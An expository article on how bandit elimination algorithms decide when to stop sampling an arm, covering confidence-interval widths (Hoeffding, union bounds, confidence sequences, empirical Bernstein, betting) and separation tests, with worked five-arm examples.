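# When to stop sampling an option: confidence-interval separation and elimination in bandit algorithms

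## The problem of deciding which options still need sampling

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random payoff, without knowing beforehand which option pays best on average. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that pay differently. Each sample uses resources, such as an hour of computing or a patient's course of treatment. A decision-maker who can tell early that one option is worse than another can stop sampling it and use the remaining samples on comparisons still in doubt. Elimination algorithms do this by keeping a confidence interval, or range of plausible values, for each option's average payoff and dropping an option once its interval lies wholly below another's.

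### Arms, payoffs and gaps

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model. A decision-maker has K options, called arms, and in each round samples one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. Each arm has a fixed payoff distribution, every sample is an independent draw from it, and payoffs lie in a bounded range, usually 0 to 1. A news site choosing among headlines fits the model, with a payoff of 1 when a visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. In a medical trial, the arms are treatments and the payoff measures how well the patient does. Both examples are idealisations, because a fixed distribution requires later visitors or patients to resemble earlier ones.

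The mean payoff of arm i, written μ_i, is the true average of its distribution. With 0/1 payoffs, it is the probability of a 1. Since μ_i is unknown, the procedure estimates it with the empirical mean, the average of the samples taken from the arm so far, which fluctuates around μ_i and converges to it as samples accumulate. The gap of arm i, written Δ_i, is the best arm's mean payoff minus μ_i. Continuing to use an arm with a large gap loses a lot of payoff on average, but such an arm is also easy to recognise as inferior.

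Suppose there are five arms with 0/1 payoffs and the means below, and the decision-maker will accept a 0.05 probability of ending with the wrong arm. This permitted probability is the error probability, δ.

| Arm | Mean payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Sampling every arm equally often and then choosing the one with the highest empirical mean is wasteful, because the closest comparison determines the number of samples for every arm. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) analyses this plan as a naive baseline. Arms 1 and 2 differ by only 0.1, and to tell them apart the paper's rule requires about 2,120 samples of each arm, or 10,600 in all. The same rule, set to a difference of 0.6, would require only about 60 samples of each arm to determine whether arm 5 is worse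 than arm 1. Equal sampling therefore takes some 2,000 more samples of arm 5 than are needed to rule it out, and none of them helps in the choice between arms 1 and 2.

A decision-maker who knew the gaps could plan in advance to give arm 5 its 60 samples and no more. But the gaps depend on the unknown means, so the decision-maker has to use the payoffs observed during sampling to decide when to stop sampling arm 5. According to Slivkins, the big flaw of uniform sampling is that its schedule ignores the payoffs already observed.

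### When a lead is large enough

In the example, dropping whichever arm trails after a few rounds would often discard the best arm. After ten samples of each, arm 2 has a higher empirical mean than arm 1 about one time in six, and the two are level about one time in five. Someone who compared just these two arms and discarded the one behind would lose arm 1 more than three times as often as the permitted 0.05. Arm 5 ties or beats arm 1 at this stage in fewer than two runs in a thousand. Ten samples are therefore plenty to rule out arm 5 but far too few to rule out arm 2, and the order of the averages alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The decision to drop an arm should depend on how large the lead is compared with the error that chance could have put into the two averages.

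A confidence interval measures that error with a range around the empirical mean, computed from the data, that misses the true mean μ_i only with some small probability chosen in advance. Half its width is the confidence radius, r, which shrinks as samples accumulate. The probability describes the method of computing intervals. μ_i is fixed, but repeating the experiment would give different intervals, and a small share of them would miss μ_i.

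Two arms are separated, or "well separated", when the data establish their order at the chosen error level. In the basic test, the lower end of one interval must lie above the upper end of the other. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), a paper on bandits with tampered payoffs, uses an equivalent rule that lets an algorithm remove an arm once another arm's empirical mean exceeds its own by more than the sum of the two radii. Suppose arms 1 and 2 have empirical means of 0.88 and 0.79, each with a radius of 0.06. The intervals run from 0.82 to 0.94 and from 0.73 to 0.85, so they overlap, and the lead of 0.09 falls short of the required 0.12. If further sampling shrinks the radii to 0.04 and the means stay the same, the lower interval ends at 0.83 and the upper one begins at 0.84, so the arms are separated. Their order can then be wrong only if at least one of the intervals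 misses its true mean.

Overlapping confidence intervals show only that the samples so far do not settle which arm is better, not that the arms are equally good, so more samples are needed. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, observe that any algorithm must sample every arm sufficiently before it can determine, with high probability, whether that arm is the best. Elimination algorithms keep sampling all the arms in the active set, meaning those not yet eliminated, and remove an arm once the samples show with high confidence that it is not the best. Testing for separation after every round creates many opportunities for a false separation to occur by chance, so the intervals have to be wide enough to account for the repeated tests.

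### Three aims

How long to keep sampling an arm depends on the goal. In the fixed-confidence setting, the goal is to identify the best arm with error probability at most δ, using as few samples as possible. The number of samples taken before stopping is the procedure's sample complexity. Jamieson and Nowak define the task so that the guarantee must hold for any set of means with a single best arm, and there is no preset limit on the number of samples. The procedure must therefore extend sampling on its own when the top two means are close.

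With a fixed budget, the number of samples is given, and the aim is to choose as well as possible when they run out. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, point out that no test is needed to end the experiment, because one can always pick the arm with the highest sample mean. The only difficulty is how to divide the budget among the arms. *Open Problem* (2023) describes the difficulty of this problem for large budgets as poorly understood compared with that of the fixed-confidence problem. Success can be measured by the probability of choosing a wrong arm or by simple regret, which is the gap of the arm finally chosen. Under simple regret, picking arm 2 in the example is a small mistake and picking arm 5 is a large one. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) recommends this measure for uses such as cartoon caption contests and some biological experiments, where the budget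 is often too small to support any meaningful guarantee about the result.

The third aim is to earn payoffs while learning. Payoffs now count during sampling, and showing a visitor a poor headline probably loses a click. Regret is the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best arm, and each sample of arm i adds Δ_i to it on average. Sampling each of the five arms once adds an average of 1.4, of which arm 5 contributes 0.6. Over the 2,120 passes of the equal-sampling plan, the total comes to almost 3,000, whereas choosing arm 1 every time would give zero regret.

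*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the doctors are trying to cure the patients in the trial, so every wrong treatment counts. A maker of face cream tests several formulas before selling one and cares about the quality of the one it sells, so testing a poor formula on a volunteer does no more harm than testing a good one.

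The aims also conflict. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the regret an algorithm guarantees during sampling, the larger the simple regret it must risk at the end. To keep regret low, an algorithm can sample inferior arms only a logarithmic number of times, and so ever more rarely, but to reduce simple regret at the fastest possible rate, it must give every arm a constant share of the samples. This result concerns long experiments. For small or moderate budgets, the same paper finds that some low-regret strategies choose better at the end than uniform sampling. *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (2018) draws the same contrast for fixed confidence, where an algorithm that is optimal for regret explores too slowly to identify the best arm efficiently, and one that is optimal for identification explores too aggressively to keep regret low. Separation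 tests are useful for all three aims, but someone judging a completed experiment should first ask which aim it served.

### When nearly best is enough

Identifying the single best arm can require a huge number of samples, even when the choice barely matters. If arm 2 had a mean of 0.899 instead of 0.8, the equal-sampling rule would require about 21 million samples of each arm. If arms 1 and 2 were headlines to be sent to ten thousand readers, choosing the better one would gain only ten clicks on average.

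An arm is ε-optimal if its mean payoff is within ε of the best arm's. Arms 1 and 2 of the original example both qualify when ε = 0.1, but only arm 1 qualifies when ε = 0.05. Settling for an ε-optimal arm makes sense when a loss of up to ε per use matters less than the samples needed to avoid it. It makes less sense when small differences add up over many uses, or when the purpose is to establish which arm is best, as in a published ranking of treatments, because the procedure may return the second-best arm.

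The tolerance has a mathematical reason as well as an economic one. Consider two arms and a fixed amount of data. For most procedures, the probability of choosing arm 1 changes smoothly as the true means change. To be 95 per cent reliable however small the gap, a procedure would have to choose arm 1 with probability at least 0.95 when it is slightly better and at most 0.05 when it is slightly worse, which is impossible if the probability changes smoothly. Hong and colleagues use this argument to explain the indifference zone, which the statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced in 1954. The experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, and the procedure is guaranteed to find the best option with the required reliability whenever it leads all the others by more than that.

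Such a guarantee applies only when one arm leads all the others by more than ε, so it doesn't cover what the procedure returns when several arms are nearly tied. A guarantee of returning an ε-optimal arm is stronger because it covers every case. Any procedure that meets this stronger guarantee also meets the weaker one, since an arm that leads all the others by more than ε is the only ε-optimal arm. Hong and colleagues report procedures that meet the weaker guarantee but not the stronger one.

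### Origins of the method

The problem grew out of crop and drug trials. Mid-twentieth-century statisticians commonly tested whether several grains or treatments had the same mean, but finding a difference did not settle which one to plant or prescribe. In 1954 Bechhofer recast the problem as one of ranking and showed how to calculate the number of observations needed for a desired probability of ranking correctly. In its simplest form, as Milton and Rizvi describe it, his approach takes a sample of the same fixed size from every population, without dropping any early, and selects the one with the largest value. This suited experiments on fields and patients, which were slow and usually ran in batches.

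Paulson (1964), in *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean*, introduced procedures that discard inferior populations during the experiment and still select the best with a specified probability, provided that it leads by a specified amount. A similar idea arose separately in planning, where the decision-maker knows how the system works but must compute the best course of action. MacQueen (working paper 1965, journal version 1966), in *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*, derived upper and lower bounds on the best achievable return. *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems* (1967) used such bounds to discard actions permanently, which cut the computation for a standard car-replacement problem by at least 75 per cent. These bounds were certain to hold, but when payoffs are unknown, the bounds come from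 samples and can be wrong.

Elimination entered machine learning in 1993 with Maron and Moore's *Hoeffding Races*, which compared predictive models on test data and dropped any model whose lowest plausible error exceeded the highest plausible error of the best model so far. The founding work for bandits is *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes*, by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2002). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and usually refers to a guarantee of an ε-optimal answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples that one of their algorithms needed depended on the actual payoffs instead of the worst case, so easy problems took fewer samples. In the full version (2006), Even-Dar and colleagues presented successive elimination for bandits alongside methods that discard actions in sequential problems whose workings the learner does not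 know in advance.

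## Setting the width of the confidence intervals

An elimination procedure removes arms for good, so its reliability depends on the confidence radius. If the radii are too small, an unlucky run of payoffs can remove the best arm. Larger radii reduce this risk, but if they are too large, the procedure keeps sampling arms it could safely have dropped. The right size depends on the permitted error, the number of arms and how often the procedure checks its intervals.

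### One arm and one look

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the usual starting point is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose someone takes t independent samples of an arm with mean μ and computes the empirical mean once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the empirical mean differs from μ by r or more is at most 2·exp(−2tr²), whatever the shape of the payoff distribution. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for r gives

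r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2t) ).

With an error probability of δ = 0.05 and t = 100 samples, the radius is about 0.136. Halving it takes four times as many samples, because the radius is proportional to 1/√t. Reducing δ tenfold, to 0.005, raises the radius only to 0.173 for the same number of samples.

### Several arms and repeated looks

With five arms there are five intervals, and any of them may miss. The union bound limits the total risk: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If each of K arms receives an equal share δ/K of the permitted error, the probability that any interval misses is at most δ. The radius becomes

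r = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2t) ),

or about 0.163 for K = 5. Since K appears only inside the logarithm, even 500 arms would raise it only to 0.223.

Both formulas assume a single look at a sample size that does not depend on the payoffs. A procedure that checks after every sample needs intervals that hold at all sample sizes together. It can't divide δ equally among them, because there is no limit to their number, but it can give later looks smaller and smaller shares. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the interval that follows an arm's t-th sample can have the share 6δ/(π²Kt²). Putting this share in place of δ in the one-look formula gives

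r = √( ln(π²Kt²/(3δ)) / (2t) ).

At t = 100 in the example, this radius is about 0.274.

The good event is the event that every arm's interval contains its true mean after every sample. Its probability is at least 1 − δ, which takes three steps to prove:

1. For one arm and one fixed t, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a miss to 2·exp(−2tr²), which equals 6δ/(π²Kt²) for the radius above.
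2. Summing over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the union bound limits the probability that this arm's interval ever misses to δ/K.
3. Summing over the K arms limits the probability of any miss at all to δ.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed t, but the procedure uses the payoffs to decide how often to sample each arm. We can treat each arm's payoffs as already written on a tape, with the procedure choosing only how far to read. The proof covers every position on every tape, so the intervals hold wherever the procedure stops reading and in whatever order it samples the arms. On the good event, every separation is therefore correct, and elimination can't remove the best arm.

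In this example, repeated looks increase the number of samples needed far more than extra arms do. With one arm and one look, 100 samples give a radius of 0.136. To reach the same radius, the formula for five arms and one look requires 144 samples of each arm, and the formula for continual checking requires 494.

Some published versions are wider still. Even-Dar and colleagues use √(ln(cKt²/δ)/t), where c is a constant greater than 4. The denominator is t, although Hoeffding's inequality allows 2t, so the radius is √2 times wider than necessary and elimination takes about twice as many samples. The version of successive elimination in Jamieson and Nowak's experiments has the same extra factor, with π²/3 as the constant. In the five-arm example, its radius at t = 100 is 0.387, and the union bound then guarantees an error probability of about 0.0001, compared with the 0.05 the user requested.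 Anyone comparing two algorithms should check that both use the same denominator, since a difference in sample counts may come from this factor alone.

### Why the one-look interval fails

The correction for repeated looks is easy to forget. Maron and Moore first present their races between predictive models with the one-look radius, then say that the confidence they have just given is incorrect. Their δ was the probability of an error for one model in one round, while a race involves many models over many rounds. They correct this with the union bound, dividing the permitted error probability by the number of models times the number of test points. They can divide it equally because the test set is finite. In the five-arm example, with a ceiling of 1,000 samples per arm, the same correction gives a radius of 0.247 at t = 100, somewhat less than the open-ended formula gives.

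An interval that isn't corrected for repeated looks will, with probability 1, eventually exclude the true mean. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which Jamieson and Nowak cite for standard normal variables. For an arm whose payoffs have standard deviation σ, the law implies that as the number of samples t grows, the empirical mean keeps returning to a distance of about σ√(2 ln ln t / t) from the true mean. The radius of an interval designed for a single look is a constant divided by √t. Because ln ln t grows without limit, the distance eventually exceeds the radius, however small δ is.

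That growth is extremely slow. For a fair coin and δ = 0.05, the distance in the law overtakes Hoeffding's one-look radius only when t is around 10¹⁷. In practice, misses become likely much earlier. If an interval misses exactly 5 per cent of the time at any one look, and each look comes after 100 times as many samples as the one before, old data make up only 1 per cent of the sample at each look. The looks are therefore almost independent, and after fourteen the chance of at least one miss is about one half. More frequent looks share more data, but they still add risk.

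Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated 10,000 runs of fair coin tosses and recorded the share of runs in which an interval had missed the true probability of heads by each point. For 95 per cent intervals from the normal approximation, this cumulative share climbed well above 5 per cent. Hoeffding's 95 per cent interval, which is designed for a single look, is wider than necessary for a fair coin and misses only about 0.7 per cent of the time at t = 100. With repeated checking, however, its cumulative share of misses gradually rises to 5 per cent.

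### Narrower intervals that allow continual checking

The union bound overstates the risk of error from checking a confidence interval repeatedly. The means after 100 and 101 samples share nearly all their data, so if one interval misses the true mean, the other probably does too, and adding the two error probabilities largely counts the same error twice.

One remedy is to divide the samples into stretches that grow geometrically. *lil' UCB* (2013) applies the union bound only at checkpoints, each at 1 + ε times the sample count of the last, and separately bounds how far the sum can stray between them. By sample t there have been about ln t / ln(1+ε) stretches, so the correction grows with ln ln t instead of ln t. The resulting bound is a finite version of the law of the iterated logarithm and holds from the first sample. It requires sub-Gaussian payoffs, whose tails are no heavier than those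 of a normal distribution of known scale. Payoffs between 0 and 1 are always sub-Gaussian, with a scale of at most 1/2.

A better growth rate doesn't guarantee a narrower interval at ordinary sample sizes. In the version that Jamieson and Nowak restate, the error probability is computed from ε and the δ in the formula, and it is larger than δ. With ε = 0.01, an error probability of 0.01 per arm requires a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The radius at t = 100 is then about 0.32, wider than the 0.274 from the plain union bound, and it is still slightly wider at t = 1,000.

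Howard and colleagues obtain smaller constants. They work with confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that all contain the true mean at once with a stated probability. They show that this property is equivalent to validity at any stopping time, so the experimenter may stop for any reason at all, including a liking for the current result. The union-bound intervals above already form a confidence sequence. For K arms with payoffs between 0 and 1, the iterated-logarithm bound of Howard and colleagues has the radius

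r = 0.85·√( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72·ln(10.4K/δ)) / t ).

They also give a normal mixture, which does not need to count looks. Take a candidate value m for the mean, and let S be the total by which the payoffs so far exceed m. For any fixed number λ, the quantity exp(λS − λ²t/8) starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if m is the true mean, does not grow on average. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, such a quantity has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, even over an unlimited run. The same holds for an average of these quantities over many values of λ. The interval keeps every m for which the average has stayed below 1/α. With normally distributed λ, the radius for payoffs between 0 and 1 is

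r = √( (t+ρ)·ln((t+ρ)/(α²ρ)) ) / (2t),

where α is δ/K and ρ is a positive number that determines the sample size at which the bound is tightest relative to chance fluctuations. The table compares the radii for five arms and δ = 0.05, with ρ = 8.5, which makes the mixture tightest at 100 samples.

| Samples per arm | One look only | Union bound over all looks | Iterated-logarithm bound | Normal mixture |
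|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.274 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

At 100 samples, the mixture interval is about a tenth wider than an interval valid for only a single look at the data. The union-bound interval would need 266 samples to be as narrow as the mixture interval.

The iterated-logarithm bound eventually becomes narrower than the mixture bound, but Howard and colleagues prefer the mixture for most experiments, because the longest feasible experiment is rarely more than a hundred times as long as the shortest. The experimenter must choose ρ to suit an expected sample size before seeing any payoffs, but a rough guess is enough. For a single arm at α = 0.05, the radius is about 3.0 standard errors at the expected sample size and about 3.6 at a hundred times that size. It is better to guess the sample size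 too low than too high, since the bound loosens only slowly after its best point.

If each arm's mean is constant, the procedure may also use the overlap of an arm's current interval and all its earlier ones, without increasing the error probability. If the overlap becomes empty, the mean has probably drifted and the data no longer fit the model.

### Taking the variance into account

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable payoffs possible within the range. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the maximum variance is 1/4, which is the variance of a fair coin flip that pays 0 or 1. Arm 1 of the example, with mean 0.9, has a variance of 0.09, and a headline that one visitor in a hundred clicks has a variance of about 0.01. The intervals above are wider than necessary for such arms.

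Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the same samples and shrink the interval when it is low. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, used them to design stopping rules with guaranteed error probabilities. Howard and colleagues give a version that remains valid under continual checking. For one arm at the 95 per cent level, its radius is

r = ( 1.7·√( V·(ln ln(2V) + 3.8) ) + 3.4·ln ln(2V) + 13 ) / t.

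Here V is the sum of the squared differences between each payoff and the average of the payoffs before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller. The terms outside the square root allow for rare large payoffs that the sample may not yet contain. They dominate at first but matter less as t grows, because they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t.

For arm 1, this radius is about 0.28 after 100 samples, which is larger than the 0.20 from the same paper's iterated-logarithm bound at the same level. After 1,000 samples it is smaller, at 0.056 compared with 0.065. The improvement is much greater for the headline with a click rate of 0.01, where the radius after 10,000 samples is about 0.006 compared with 0.021.

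Putting the estimated variance into a formula that assumes the variance is known is not safe. A headline with a click rate of 0.01 receives no clicks from its first 100 visitors about 37 per cent of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and a naive interval calculated this way would shrink to a single, wrong value. Howard and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 100,000 samples for each of several distributions, and at a success rate of 0.01 their naive interval missed the true mean too often. The empirical Bernstein interval was only slightly wider in large samples and kept to its stated error rate. A third method, based on the fact that the mean of a 0/1 payoff also determines its variance, did about as well. On a distribution with a rare, very large value, only the empirical Bernstein interval was both narrow and reliable.

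Confidence intervals built from bets can also exploit low variance. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) set up a separate game for each candidate mean m. The statistician starts each game with one unit of money and bets on each payoff before seeing it, at odds that are fair if m is the true mean. Nobody can expect to profit from fair odds, so a large profit is evidence against m. If the statistician excludes each m once the money in its game reaches 1/α, the probability of ever excluding the true mean is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

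Suppose the candidate is 0.5 for arm 1. The statistician bets half the money on payoffs above 0.5 and the other half on payoffs below it. A simple upward bet multiplies its half by 1.5 after each payoff of 1 and by 0.5 after each payoff of 0. If 90 per cent of payoffs are 1, the total typically reaches 100 units after about 18 samples, which excludes 0.5 at α = 0.01. The union-bound interval at the same level excludes 0.5 only after about 42 samples, even if the empirical mean is exactly 0.9.

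Better strategies adjust the size of the bet to the payoffs seen so far. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, such bets gave much narrower intervals than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein methods they tested, including on asymmetric payoffs with low variance. The limits on the payoffs must be known, but the variance need not be. The method takes more computation than a closed formula because the program must track the bettor's money for a range of candidate means.

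### Payoffs with heavy tails

Some payoffs, such as insurance losses or sales per customer, have no useful upper limit. A payoff of a million that occurs once in a million samples adds 1 to an arm's mean, but 99.9 per cent of experiments with 1,000 samples will not contain one. *Near Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* notes that no informative guarantee is possible without some assumption about the distribution, and that an assumption about the tails can replace known limits on the payoffs.

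If the variance is bounded, the algorithm can replace the empirical mean with a robust mean, which a few extreme payoffs can't move far. A common choice is the median of means. The algorithm splits the t samples into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the standard deviation is at most σ, each block average is within 2σ√(k/t) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, by Chebyshev's inequality. The median can be further away only if at least half the block averages are, which has probability at most exp(−k/8) by Hoeffding's inequality.

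With 37 blocks this probability is below 0.01, and the radius is about 12σ/√t, nearly five times that of a 99 per cent interval for normal data. A more careful analysis can reduce the constant 12, but small samples are still less informative when the tails are heavy. If the algorithm checks the intervals continually, the number of blocks must rise slowly with t so that the error shares add up to δ, as in the union bound above. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) dates robust methods for heavy-tailed bandits to 2013.

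### Guarantees that hold only for large samples

All the intervals so far have an error guarantee at every sample size, but they need a known range, scale or variance bound. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) relaxes the guarantee instead. Its intervals extend the normal approximation to continual checking, using the estimated variance and only weak assumptions about the tails. Their error probability is correct only in the limit. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes these from exact sequences that start late, whose guarantee holds in full from a finite starting point.

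*Exploration in the Limit* (Cho and Kallus, 2026) applies the large-sample approach to finding the best arm. The procedure cannot stop before a minimum sample size, t₀. For each arm, it tests whether that arm is the best by comparing it with a weighted combination of the others, and it rules the arm out once a lower bound on the combination's advantage rises above zero. As t₀ grows, the limiting probability of a wrong answer is at most the chosen level. Payoffs must have an upper limit, but the user needn't know it. The method can use information about each individual, such as a visitor's past purchases, to reduce the noise in the comparison.

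Cho and Kallus observed error rates of at most 0.02 in simulations with four and five arms, a permitted error of 0.1 and a t₀ of only 100. Their method needed about as many samples as the best existing ones when payoffs were 0 or 1 and there was no information about individuals. It needed up to a third fewer when payoffs were less variable, a case in which exact methods still allow for the worst case. The exact methods' error rates were also at most 0.02, so the simulations do not show how the approximation behaves on a problem where errors are common. Cho and Kallus advise against relying on the approximation when experiments are short and exact guarantees matter.

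Their theorem also requires the probability of sampling each arm to stay above some positive minimum. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary elimination, which stops sampling an arm once the test rules it out.

### Cheap scores with audited corrections

Sometimes the payoff is expensive to observe but a cheap substitute is available. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a firm choosing among customer-service systems. A language model can score a conversation for about one cent, while a human review costs about twenty. The model's scores may be biased, and by different amounts for different systems. If they are, collecting more scores only makes the firm more certain of a ranking that may be wrong. Ao and colleagues prove that, for any method that never uses human reviews, there are two situations with identical scores but different best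 systems, so the method errs at least half the time in one of them.

Reviewing only the doubtful cases and averaging them doesn't work either, since doubtful cases are unrepresentative. Ao and colleagues split each arm's mean into the average score plus the average correction, where a correction is the human rating minus the score. They record each case's probability of review and divide each observed correction by that probability. A reviewed case that had a one-in-ten chance of review thus counts ten times, to represent similar cases that nobody reviewed. This removes the selection bias, provided every case has at least some minimum probability of review. Each arm's interval combines a confidence sequence for the score with another for the correction.

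Infrequent reviews make the interval much wider. Under the paper's range-based formula, the correction's radius is roughly 2/π_min times the score's radius, where π_min is the minimum probability of review, so it is about twenty times as large when π_min is 0.1. A variance-adaptive interval could be much narrower, since corrections are often small. In a test on support tickets, the procedure found the best model in all 40 trials at 90 per cent lower review cost.

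The constant 5.2 in the printed formula should be 10.4, because the interval is two-sided and Howard and colleagues give 5.2 for a one-sided bound. With 5.2, the formula guarantees only that the error probability is at most 2δ, rather than δ. Using 10.4 widens the radii by about 4 per cent.

### Choosing an interval

The choice depends mainly on what the experimenter knows about the payoffs before sampling begins.

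| Data | Suitable interval | What the experimenter must know |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in a known range, a few scheduled looks | Hoeffding, with δ divided by arms times looks | Range and number of looks |
| 0/1 payoffs, continual checking | Betting, or a mixture designed for 0/1 payoffs | Nothing further |
| Other payoffs in a known range, variance low or unknown | Betting or empirical Bernstein | Range |
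| Unbounded payoffs with normal-like tails | Normal mixture | Scale of the noise |
| Heavy-tailed payoffs | Robust mean | A limit on the variance |
| Long experiments with an unknown range | Large-sample sequence | That an approximate error guarantee is acceptable |
| Cheap scores with some audits | Score plus reweighted correction | Probability of each audit |

For the five-arm example, betting or a mixture designed for 0/1 payoffs would be the natural choice, and the normal mixture is a reasonable alternative for anyone who wants a closed formula. Scheduled looks are also competitive. With ten looks, the Hoeffding radius at t = 100 is 0.195, compared with 0.179 for the normal mixture, and the calculation fits on one line.

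A known payoff range is usually a safer basis than an assumed noise scale, because underestimating the scale makes every interval too narrow. The experimenter should choose the method before looking at the payoffs. Computing several intervals and keeping the narrowest makes a false separation more likely, as repeated looks do, unless the experimenter also divides δ among the methods.

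## Testing whether two options are separated

When two arms have n samples each, and so the same radius r, the basic test declares them separated if their sample means differ by more than 2r. The test is easy to apply and to check afterwards, and it works with any of the intervals in the previous section, but it requires more evidence than necessary. For the closest comparisons, a sharper test can halve the number of samples, and a test that ignores small differences can reduce it much further.

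The means of arms 1 and 2 in the example differ by 0.1. Suppose the observed lead equals this gap, as it does on average. The test then separates the arms once the Hoeffding radius shrinks to half the gap. With one planned look, five arms and δ = 0.05, that takes n = ln(200)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060 samples of each arm. In a real run the lead fluctuates, so the test would still fail to separate the arms about half the time at that count. The counts below are therefore useful for comparing tests, but an experimenter should plan for more samples.

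### One interval for the difference

Comparing a separate confidence interval for each option allows for both averages being wrong by a full radius at once, in opposite directions. This rarely happens with independent samples, so a single interval around the difference between the averages can be narrower than the combined width of the two intervals.

The lead is a sum of 2n independent terms, each of them a payoff divided by n, with a plus sign for one arm and a minus sign for the other. Each term has a range of 1/n. In its general form, Hoeffding's inequality says that such a sum strays from its mean by s or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2s²/R), where R is the sum of the squared ranges. Here R = 2n × 1/n² = 2/n, so the bound is 2·exp(−ns²). Giving the difference the same error share as each separate interval had, δ/K, leads to

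s = √( ln(2K/δ) / n ).

The separate intervals require a lead of 2r = √(2·ln(2K/δ)/n), which is √2 times the lead required by the interval for the difference. Since the required lead is proportional to 1/√n, testing the difference needs half the samples, or about 530 of each arm. In the first section's example, empirical means of 0.88 and 0.79 with radii of 0.06 gave overlapping intervals because the lead of 0.09 was less than 0.12. The interval for the difference has a radius of 0.06 × √2, or about 0.085, so the same data separate the arms.

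The right error share depends on which errors the experimenter wants to avoid. Five arms form ten pairs, but only four include the best arm, and an error in one of those can eliminate the best arm only if it makes that arm look worse than the other. If the sole aim is never to drop the best arm, a one-sided share of δ/4 is enough and the count falls to 438. For a published ranking, in which all ten orders should be right, the count rises to about 600.

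With radii r₁ and r₂, the separate test requires a lead of r₁ + r₂, while the joint test requires √(r₁² + r₂²). The joint test's lead is proportionally smallest, relative to the separate test's, when the two arms have the same number of samples. If one arm has 100 samples and the other 10,000, it is only about 9 per cent smaller.

Subtracting arm 2's t-th payoff from arm 1's and treating the differences as one series gives no improvement over separate intervals. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives 2·exp(−ns²/2). Solving for s gives exactly 2r, because this bound must also cover pairs in which one arm's payoff is 1 whenever the other's is 0. The factor of √2 comes entirely from the independence of the two arms' samples. If a shared cause moves both payoffs, the narrower interval may be invalid, but separate intervals remain valid.

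### The likelihood-ratio test

Another way to test an order is to ask how badly the data would fit if the order were wrong. The likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of the estimated means with the fit of the nearest means under which the trailing arm would be at least as good. For two arms, those nearest means are equal. With normal payoffs of known variance σ² and sample counts N₁ and N₂, the best common value is the average of all the samples pooled together. The logarithm of the ratio then works out as

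(difference in empirical means)² / ( 2σ²·(1/N₁ + 1/N₂) ),

and the test separates the arms when this number passes a threshold.

For payoffs known only to lie between 0 and 1, the safe value of σ² is 1/4. With that value and n samples of each option, the formula reduces to n times the squared lead. With a threshold of ln(2K/δ), this is the same test as the interval for the difference, so it needs the same 530 samples.

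The gain comes from knowing more about the payoffs. For 0/1 payoffs, the logarithm of the ratio is N₁·kl(p₁, p) + N₂·kl(p₂, p), where p₁ and p₂ are the empirical means, p is the pooled average, and kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1−a)·ln((1−a)/(1−b)). With means of 0.9 and 0.8, each further pair of samples adds about 0.0199, compared with 0.01 when the formula uses σ² = 1/4. Reaching the same threshold would then take about 266 samples of each arm. Fewer samples are needed because the true variances of arms 1 and 2, 0.09 and 0.16, are well below 1/4. In practice the reduction is smaller, because thresholds with a proven guarantee for 0/1 payoffs are somewhat higher than ln(2K/δ).

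Many adaptive algorithms use this test only to decide when to stop, and they require the evidence against every rival to be strong enough at the same moment. Tirinzoni and Degenne (2022), in *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification*, instead rule out possibilities one at a time. Once the ratio against "arm j is better than arm i" passes the threshold, that possibility stays excluded, even if later payoffs lower the ratio. They prove that this never delays stopping when the sampling and threshold are the same. The threshold must be valid at all times simultaneously, like the intervals in the previous section.

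### A smallest gap that matters

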